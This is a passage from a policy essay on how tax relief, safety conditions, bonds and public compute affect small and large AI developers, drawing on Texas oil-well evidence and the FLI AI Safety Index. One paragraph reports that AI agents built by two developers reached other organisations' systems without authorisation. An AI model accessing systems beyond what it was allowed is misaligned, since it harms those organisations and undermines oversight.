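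Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases from a well, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig. Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual firms, so this figure doesn't show that small firms caused them. The fall is 51 percent when he uses Louisiana, which had no such reform, as a comparison. No other result changes as much, and his estimate of how many firms the rule drove out is about the same either way.

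The bond increased what small firms had to lose without making them any larger, so much of the difference in care came from their incentives. But only part of the improvement came from firms changing how they worked. The rest came from firms with the worst records leaving the market and their production moving to larger firms that followed the rules, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The total loss of output seems to have been modest. Small firms that stayed cut production by about 5 percent, and Boomhower finds that some of the lost production may have done more harm than good.

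Large firms are partly responsible for the poor record of small ones. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, follow American oil and gas wells as they change owners. Wells that bring in little revenue are especially likely to pass to firms with low revenue. They keep producing about as much as similar wells, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 a well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so an owner can save a lot by selling to a firm that may never plug the well. Counting unplugged wells only against their last owners makes small firms look less careful than large ones, although both agreed to the sales.

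### New firms and new technology

The evidence on whether new firms take less care is mixed. Becker and Henderson's finding about air quality and new, small plants may have more to do with inspection than with new owners, since inspectors rarely visited these plants.

By contrast, Kaplow reports that Snyder, Miller and Stavins (2003) found that regulation reduced pollution from chlorine manufacturing mainly by causing firms with the dirtier technology to close. The dirtier processes were the older ones, so the firms that closed were not careless new firms. Exempting new plants would have done less damage in this industry than exempting old ones, as governments often do.

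Two studies of company accounts cited by Kaplow address exemptions more directly. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found signs that companies stayed small to avoid stricter reporting rules. Holder, Karim and Robin found that these companies' reporting suffered, even compared with companies only moderately above the exemption threshold. Companies just above and just below a threshold are similar in size, so the exemption is a more likely cause of the difference than smallness. But the companies that chose to stay below the threshold may also have been the ones with the most to hide.

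### What carries over to AI

A firm with little to lose has less reason to pay for testing, whether it drills wells or trains models. The long delay that Ringleb and Wiggins describe also applies to AI, because a start-up can publish a model's parameters, run out of money and close before anybody misuses the model. The transfer of risk from large firms to small ones has a parallel in partnerships between cloud companies and start-ups, where the start-up could train the model that the cloud company sells.

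But "small" means something different in drilling and in AI. Four-fifths of Texas operators had annual revenue below about $1 million in 2010 prices, while many AI entrants have raised far more than that from investors. Their owners stand to lose the market value of the company as well as its cash, so a start-up with $50 million in the bank and a valuation of $5 billion is much less judgment-proof than it looks from its accounts. This is a reason to worry less that well-funded entrants will ignore large but ordinary accidents. A tiny company fine-tuning an open model is much more like the smallest drillers, so this reasoning does not apply to it.

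Harm from wells in Texas is also easier to trace than harm from AI. Researchers can count unplugged wells and look up who drilled them, and the damage from a well stays nearby. Nobody has a comparable count of AI harm per unit of compute. The damage from an openly published model depends mostly on who uses it, and the developer may never learn of it. No record like Boomhower's, which covers several thousand firms of every size under the same rule, exists for AI.

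### How independent reviewers grade AI developers

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known comparison of developers, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. Seven independent experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. One of the seven, Robert Trager, co-wrote the model of compute subsidies in the previous section. The overall score is an average on the American grading scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The "Current harms" area covers safety tests of the models themselves, privacy, incidents and military use.

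| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
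| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The grades are some evidence that new developers take less care. The three developers with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023 and are the newest of the nine. But the next newest, Anthropic, was founded in 2021 and has the highest score.

Size is a poor guide to a company's score. Meta is one of the largest companies in the world and scores half as much as Anthropic. Alibaba Cloud, part of another very large company, scores almost the same as the much smaller Z.ai. A company's rank can also change quickly without a change in its size. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. These changes suggest that a company's management and priorities matter more than its resources.

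The Institute chose the nine developers mainly for having had some of the most capable models, so all of them are large by ordinary standards. At best, the index compares large developers with very large ones. It includes no university spin-offs and no start-ups that refine other companies' models, which are the firms that most tax exemptions are meant to help.

The grades also mix care with openness. The experts relied mainly on what companies had published, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. The five developers that answered its survey also had the five highest scores. xAI answered in earlier editions but not this one, and its rank fell. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also lets a company describe precautions that outsiders would not otherwise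 know about. Two of the indicators are completing the survey and endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so even a very careful company could lose marks on both.

Large developers can more easily afford the documents and teams that earn high grades. The gap between developers is sometimes smaller where grades depend more on how the models behave. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud fail in risk assessment but get a C- for current harms, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. The current harms grade is still partly based on judgments about companies' conduct, so it does not measure only the harm a model does. Comparing countries is also difficult because Chinese developers work under more binding rules and publish fewer voluntary commitments. The Institute gave the experts a summary of Chinese regulation to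 help them allow for this.

None of the leading developers scores above a D+ for its plans to control systems that match or exceed people, and the four highest-ranked have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Some now say that pausing will depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. The race models would predict this behaviour from developers with close rivals, and the size of these developers did not prevent it.

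### Why large developers have more incidents

Large developers also produce systems that can do more damage, including Anthropic and OpenAI, the two most careful developers by the Institute's grades. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks on them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, in June 2026, and days later the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. OpenAI's Sol later faced similar restrictions.

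Later that summer it emerged that AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had reached other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. The grades rest on earlier evidence and do not reflect this. The incidents count seriously against both companies' precautions, but they do not show that smaller developers are safer. An agent has to be very capable to break into a well-defended system, and a developer has to monitor its agents to discover that one did. A small developer with weaker agents and no monitoring would therefore have a clean record even if it were careless.

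Lawsuits are also hard to compare across companies. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. Companies with hundreds of millions of users would face more of these lawsuits even if their products were safer than everyone else's.

A small company's clean record is weak evidence of how safe its product is. If a product has caused no serious incidents among n users, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, the usual 95 percent upper limit. Suppose a large developer has 500 million users and 50 serious incidents, or 0.1 per million. A small developer with a million users and no incidents could have a true rate of up to about 3 per million, 30 times the large developer's rate. It could also be far safer than the large developer.

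### Harm per unit and total harm

Size predicts care fairly well among firms with almost nothing to lose, but poorly among the AI developers large enough to have been graded. There is hardly any evidence on the many AI companies in between. The Texas results are a reason to worry about those companies, but they don't justify assuming that an AI start-up is as careless as a failing driller.

Even a small difference in care can change whether an exemption is worthwhile. In the earlier example, exempting the entrant saved $20 in compliance costs and lost society $15, an average of 50 cents on each of 30 extra units. If each of the entrant's units did $1.17 of harm instead of $1, the gain would disappear. If each did $3, three times as much and roughly the ratio for rule-breaking in Texas, the loss would be $75, nearly four times the saving.

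Harm per unit is the right comparison for setting a tax rate and for judging relief that moves business from one developer to another. If the entrant's units do $1.50 of harm each and the incumbent's do $1, total harm rises by $50 when the entrant takes 100 units from the incumbent. If the relief leads the entrant to use 100 units that nobody would otherwise have used, total harm rises by $150. In Texas, business instead moved from firms with worse records to firms with better ones, so harm per well fell even where production continued.

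Total harm is a better guide than harm per unit to where a government should send its inspectors. An entrant that does $3 of harm with each of its 100 units does $300 in all, while an incumbent that does $1 of harm with each of its 1,000 units does $1,000. If one inspection would halve a developer's harm, inspecting the incumbent would prevent $500 of harm, and inspecting the entrant would prevent $150. The entrant would be the better choice only if it did more than $10 of harm per unit, which is possible for a small company that publishes a dangerous model with no safeguards. The government could not identify such a company from its tax return or compute use.

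## Attaching safety conditions to tax relief and public compute

A developer's size is a poor guide to how careful it is, so a government can make relief depend on what the developer does. But checking conduct costs money, and the cost falls hardest on the small developers that the relief is meant to help. Whether the checks are worth it depends on how much harm careless entrants would do without them.

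### The cost of helping a careless entrant

Relief moves some business from the incumbent to the entrant and creates some that would not otherwise exist. Suppose d units of compute move and n units are new. If the entrant does h_e of harm per unit and the incumbent h_i, relief pays only if its competition benefit, B, exceeds

(h_e − h_i)·d + h_e·n.

B is what society gains from a stronger entrant, such as lower prices, better products and less paperwork. The first term covers the units that move, and the second covers the new units.

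In one example, tax relief shifts 50 units from an incumbent to an entrant and leads the entrant to produce 20 more. If the entrant does $3 of harm per unit and the incumbent does $1, the relief adds $160 of harm (2 × 50 + 3 × 20). If both take equal care and do $1 of harm per unit, it adds $20. A competition benefit of $100 would therefore justify the relief in the second case but not in the first. If the entrant takes more care than the incumbent and does 50 cents of harm per unit, total harm falls by $15, and the relief is worthwhile even without a competition benefit.

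The form of relief affects n, since an exemption makes the entrant's next unit cheaper and an equal credit does not.

The test also assumes that the incumbent stays as careful as before, but the race models give some reason to doubt this when the entrant is close behind. If each of the incumbent's remaining 950 units did 10 cents more harm, that would add $95 to either total. A condition on the entrant's relief can't prevent this because it doesn't apply to the incumbent, so safety rules near the frontier have to cover both companies.

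### Relief from the tax but not from safety duties

The simplest condition is that small developers exempt from the tax must still meet safety duties, such as testing a model before release, securing its parameters and reporting incidents. A safety regulator would check compliance, so the tax authority would need no new expertise. But a developer that owes no tax files no return, so the regulator may not know it exists. Exempt developers should therefore still have to register, perhaps with a one-page form.

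Suppose that working safely costs a developer $100 plus 50 cents a unit and cuts the harm from each unit from $3 to $1. The entrant would spend $150 on its 100 units and prevent $200 of harm, so the duty is worthwhile. But the entrant would pay $1.50 a unit, while the incumbent, with 1,000 units, would pay 60 cents. This 90-cent gap is five times the 18-cent gap that the tax's paperwork created, so keeping the duties can entrench the incumbent more than the tax does. If the regulator covered the $100 by running the standard tests for every developer, both would pay 50 cents a unit.

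The most likely failure is weak enforcement. If the regulator inspects one small developer in ten each year, a fine has to exceed $1,500 to outweigh the $150 an entrant saves by ignoring the rules. An entrant with $500 in the bank can't pay that, so its expected loss is only $50 and it ignores the rules. A bigger fine wouldn't change this, so the government has to inspect more often or withhold something the entrant wants until it complies.

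### Rates based on assessed risk

A tax can encourage developers to work more safely if its rate depends on how safely they work. The theory comes from Kaplow's exemption model, in which firms above a threshold must use a safer method. The model becomes much simpler if the government also taxes each unit an amount equal to the harm it does, so that units made with the safer method are taxed less, and lets each firm choose its method.

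With the figures above, the tax is $1 per unit for safe work and $3 per unit otherwise. A developer with q units pays 100 + 0.5q + q if it works safely and 3q if it doesn't, so safe work is cheaper above about 67 units. The entrant works safely and pays $250 instead of $300. A developer with 50 units doesn't, because it would pay $175 instead of $150. This is also best for society, since the safer method would cost $125 and prevent only $100 of harm. Because each developer bears the full cost of its decisions, it makes the same choice a perfectly informed government would make for it.

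To set these taxes, the regulator has to know the harm per unit with and without the safer method, and observe how many units each developer uses with each method. It doesn't need to know any developer's costs, or even how costs vary across the industry.

Once both taxes are set correctly, a compulsory rule with a size threshold cannot improve the outcome and may worsen it. If the threshold is too low, the rule forces some firms to use the safer method even though it costs them more than the harm it prevents. If it is too high, the rule bars some firms that would like to use the safer method and pay the lower tax. For an AI tax, this is a reason to let any small developer volunteer for assessment.

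Kaplow also considers a simple exemption, where the government taxes only firms above the threshold. He finds that if there are firms above, at and below the threshold, the best tax on the larger firms is less than the harm they do, and may be zero, because a full tax would lead too many of them to shrink to escape it. A poorly designed exemption can therefore also weaken the case for taxing large developers fully.

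The theory leaves out reasons for favouring small firms, such as difficulty in raising capital, so it neither supports nor rules out extra help for entrants. It also assumes that the government can see which method a firm uses. In AI, an assessor, perhaps a public agency or an accredited private company, would check the method and issue a certificate, which the tax authority would use to decide which rate to apply. Developers without a certificate would pay $3.

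Assessors make mistakes, and these hurt small developers most. Suppose an assessor passes a careless developer with probability f and fails a careful one with probability g. Working safely then saves a developer, on average,

2(1 − f − g)

dollars of tax a unit. The entrant needs to save $1.50 a unit to cover the cost of the safer method, so it stops bothering once the two error rates add up to more than 25 percent. The incumbent needs only 60 cents and keeps working safely until they exceed 70 percent. Nobody knows the error rates for AI, but the Future of Life Institute's difficulty in separating careful companies from talkative ones suggests that they would be high at first. They would be higher still if developers could choose and pay their own assessors, because a strict assessor would lose customers. The government could avoid this by assigning assessors and collecting the fees itself.

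### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

Kaplow's regulator knows the harm. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues nobody does, and the developer is more optimistic than the public.

If the government charges for damage after it happens, optimism can lead a developer to take too little care. A developer that expects a careless unit to do 40 cents of harm and a careful one 20 cents will not spend 50 cents a unit on care to save 20 cents. Taxes of $3 on a careless unit and $1 on a careful one, payable in advance, give the developer the same reason to take care whatever it believes about the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar result for the final decision to release a system, even if the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs.

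The tax fails at the trial stage, before release. An optimistic developer expects good trial results and a profitable release, so it tries the system on too many people. If the regulator asks about the developer's beliefs to correct the rate, the developer has reason to feign pessimism and pay less. A single rate for all developers can be right only for the average one.

The two-stage approval process that Guerreiro and colleagues propose works regardless of what the developer believes. They note that a tax could have the same effect if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the approved plan, as could a subsidy for developers that chose the right trial size. Either would work only because the regulator had already decided what the developer should do, so either would be a safety condition enforced through the tax system.

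Assessed rates suit harms that the government can estimate, such as fraud with models already in use. New capabilities need a required trial first, because without one, nobody knows whether the right rate is $1 or $3. But a required trial may be harder on start-ups, which may have to pay participants, while an incumbent with millions of users can easily find volunteers.

### Credits for certified safety work

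Some reformers would reward safety without taxing anything else. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. They think American politicians will reject rules that seem to handicap American firms against China, and argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable. They propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure products, and a mechanism that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

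In the more detailed version given by Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed an earlier draft, eligible spending would include training staff in secure design, testing systems against attack, and research on making AI behave as intended and on understanding its decisions. Customers would get their credit for products that met standards from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The purpose is to create demand that may not otherwise exist. Arbel (2026) notes in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from its safety campaign.

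The tax authority would check the claims. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) suggests that the authority could draw on its experience with the ordinary research credit, require detailed records and use industry benchmarks as they emerge. The proposal is modelled on the Orphan Drug Tax Credit, which rewards companies for developing drugs for rare diseases. But as Narotzki notes, drug research has clear regulatory endpoints and AI safety does not. He reports that the professors behind the proposal recognise the lack of accepted measures and the tax authority's limited expertise. They would start with broad categories of spending and refine them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour the companies that spend least on safety.

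Broad categories make it easier for developers to relabel ordinary work as qualifying work. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a 25 percent credit covering eight areas, including data privacy and AI governance as well as AI safety. A careful business would do much of this work anyway. Under that credit, a developer that relabelled $20 million of ordinary engineering would collect $5 million from the public for no additional work.

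The group tries to limit this by paying only companies that publish their AI security research and spend more on it than they did the year before, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The rule helps new companies, which had no spending the year before, but it could make safety budgets erratic. If the rule is applied literally, a developer that spends $10 million every year gets nothing after the first, while one that alternates between spending nothing and $20 million gets $5 million every second year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) adds the condition that companies maintain a public policy on matters such as risk assessment, incident response and human oversight. Officials could easily check for such a policy, but companies could also easily fake compliance.

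A 25 percent credit would also be too small to get developers with few assets to test. In the earlier example, $20 million of testing prevents $30 million of expected harm, but a developer with $100 million in assets gains only $3 million from it. The credit cuts the developer's cost to $15 million, which is still five times the gain. Only developers with between $500 million and $667 million in assets would start testing because of the credit. To persuade a developer with $100 million, the credit would have to cover 85 percent of the cost, which would create a strong incentive to relabel other spending as testing. It would also have to be refundable to help entrants without profits.

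### Tax benefits with conditions in Senator Warner's bills

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed tying a tax benefit to conduct. *A Framework for America's AI Future*, from his office, describes a set of bills from July 2026, including his *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would end the immediate write-off of equipment for AI data centres unless they had a Gold or Platinum rating from LEED, a private certification scheme for green buildings. The Energy Secretary and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency could accept another standard at least as strict.

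The condition concerns energy and water, not AI safety. The framework proposes compulsory testing of frontier models before release, led by the National Security Agency, but in a separate bill with no link to tax. Warner's data-centre bill is therefore useful mainly as an example of how a conditional tax benefit would work.

Its best feature is that the tax authority only needs to see a certificate and has almost nothing to judge. Because the bill refers to the most recent version of LEED, the standard can rise without a new law. An AI safety condition could work the same way if a comparable certificate existed, though Congress would be giving a private body some control over who gets a tax benefit.

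The bill treats small companies much less favourably. Its disclosure rules apply only to data centres that need at least 25 megawatts, but its tax rules have no minimum size. A data centre counts as an AI data centre if it has a single GPU and uses at least 20 percent of its capacity for AI. Lautz and colleagues point out that the bill doesn't explain how to measure that share. Because the tax rules cover any property used in such a centre, a start-up that keeps its own servers in rented space would lose the write-off if the landlord had no certificate, even though the start-up doesn't control the building, whereas an incumbent that owns its data centres can design them to qualify.

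The reward is also small. Writing off $1 million of equipment at once, instead of over the standard five-year schedule, saves about $17,000 for a profitable company with a 21 percent tax rate and a 5 percent annual cost of capital. A company without profits saves nothing at first. Lautz and colleagues assume in their central estimate that only 10 percent of the affected data centres would have the certificate. On that assumption, the bill raises $29.9 billion over ten years, mostly by collecting tax earlier, and changes little about how companies build.

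Another of Warner's bills in the U.S. Senate may undercut his own condition. The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* would pay for worker training and, according to his framework, deny the write-off to AI data centres for five years. The framework mentions no exception for certified buildings. If there is none and both bills passed, a company that earned the certificate could not claim the write-off until the five years were over.

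Warner introduced the data-centre bill on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5054 (119th) Full Analysis*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless he introduces it again.

### Insurance and bonds

A government could also limit relief to developers that carry insurance or post a bond, which they forfeit if they cause harm. An insurer has more reason than an assessor to check a developer carefully, because the insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk.

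The cost burdens entrants more than it appears to. Suppose each developer has to deposit $2 per unit of compute, equal to the extra harm a careless unit does. The entrant deposits $200 and the incumbent $2,000. At the financing costs of 15 and 5 percent used earlier, the deposit costs the entrant $30 a year, or 30 cents a unit, and the incumbent $100 a year, or 10 cents a unit. This 20-cent gap is larger than the one the relief was meant to close. An insurance policy ties up less money, but an insurer will charge more to a company with no track record.

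Bonds changed behaviour in the Texas oil fields, where harm is easy to trace. They would suit similarly traceable AI harms, such as a leak of customers' data, much better than misuse of an openly published model. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe. If a policy covers losses only up to $1 billion, the premium reflects only those losses and gives the developer no reason to prevent larger ones.

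Taking back tax benefits after a failure, as Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose, has the same weakness as a fine, because the developer owes the money when it is least able to pay. The government could instead withhold the relief, collecting the full $100 from the entrant and returning it after a year without a breach. This costs the entrant $15 in financing, three-quarters of what it spends on paperwork. A year is also too short to reveal many of the harms that matter.

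### Safety terms for public compute

An agency that runs public computers can see what people do on them, which a tax authority can't. It can also stop a project before it causes harm. It could require users who train powerful models to keep the parameters secure, report incidents and let it test the models.

An entrant will accept safety terms only if they cost it less than the compute is worth. A free allocation of 40 units, at the earlier value of $3 each, is worth $120. If the terms required the entrant to work safely on all 100 of its units, at a cost of $150, it would turn the compute down. If the agency ran the standard tests on its own machines and covered $100 of that cost, the terms would cost the entrant $50 and it would accept. Public testing may therefore be a better use of a small budget than more free compute, though it would need its own funding.

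Releasing compute in instalments gives the agency more influence. If it released 10 units at first and the other 30 after the model passed its tests, the entrant would still have $90 to lose when the tests began. After the last instalment it would have nothing to lose, and nobody can recall parameters once a developer has published them. A developer could also do its harmless work on public machines and its dangerous work on rented ones, so the terms should cover everything it does with a model, wherever it trained the model. Full terms would be pointless for most students and researchers who use public compute, so the agency could reserve them for allocations above a certain size.

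### How the packages compare

The table applies each package to the running example, holding the incumbent at 1,000 units and the entrant at 100. The graduated rate is 50 cents per unit on the first 100 units and $1 after that, both exemptions cover 150 units, and the equal credit is $20. Public compute gives the entrant six free units, enough to offset its higher compliance cost. Conditional relief taxes developers that an assessor finds careful at $1 per unit and others at $3, and gives the careful ones a $20 credit.

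Revenue is what remains after the government pays for credits and compute, before subtracting the cost of checking. The last column shows how much of the harm the entrant's net payments to the government would fail to cover if it were careless and did $300 of harm.

| Package | Tax on the next unit | Effect on entry | Room for avoidance | Revenue | Uncovered harm from a careless entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
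| Flat tax | $1 for everyone | Entrant pays 18 cents a unit more than the incumbent | Little, as splitting saves no tax | $1,100 | $200 |
| Graduated rates | 50 cents up to 100 units, then $1 | Entrant pays 27 cents a unit less | Splitting into ten saves the incumbent $270 after filing costs | $1,000 | $250 |
| Cliff exemption | Nothing up to 150 units, then $1, with a jump of $171 at the threshold | Free to start, but growing past 150 units may not pay | Bunching; splitting saves $1,020 | $1,000 | $300 |
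| Allowance | Nothing up to 150 units, then $1 | Free to start, with only a small barrier to growth | Splitting saves $870 | $850 | $300 |
| Equal credit | $1, except for the very smallest if the credit is not refundable | Both pay the same per unit | Sham developers, if the credit is refundable | $1,060 | $220 |
| Public compute | $1, if the free allocation is fixed | Both pay the same per unit, if start-ups qualify | Sham applicants; partners of large companies | $1,082 | $218 |
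| Conditional relief | $1 if careful, $3 if not | Tax is equal per unit, but safe work costs the entrant 90 cents a unit more unless the government pays for tests | Relabelled safety work; lenient assessors | $1,060 if both are careful | None if the assessor is right, $220 if not |
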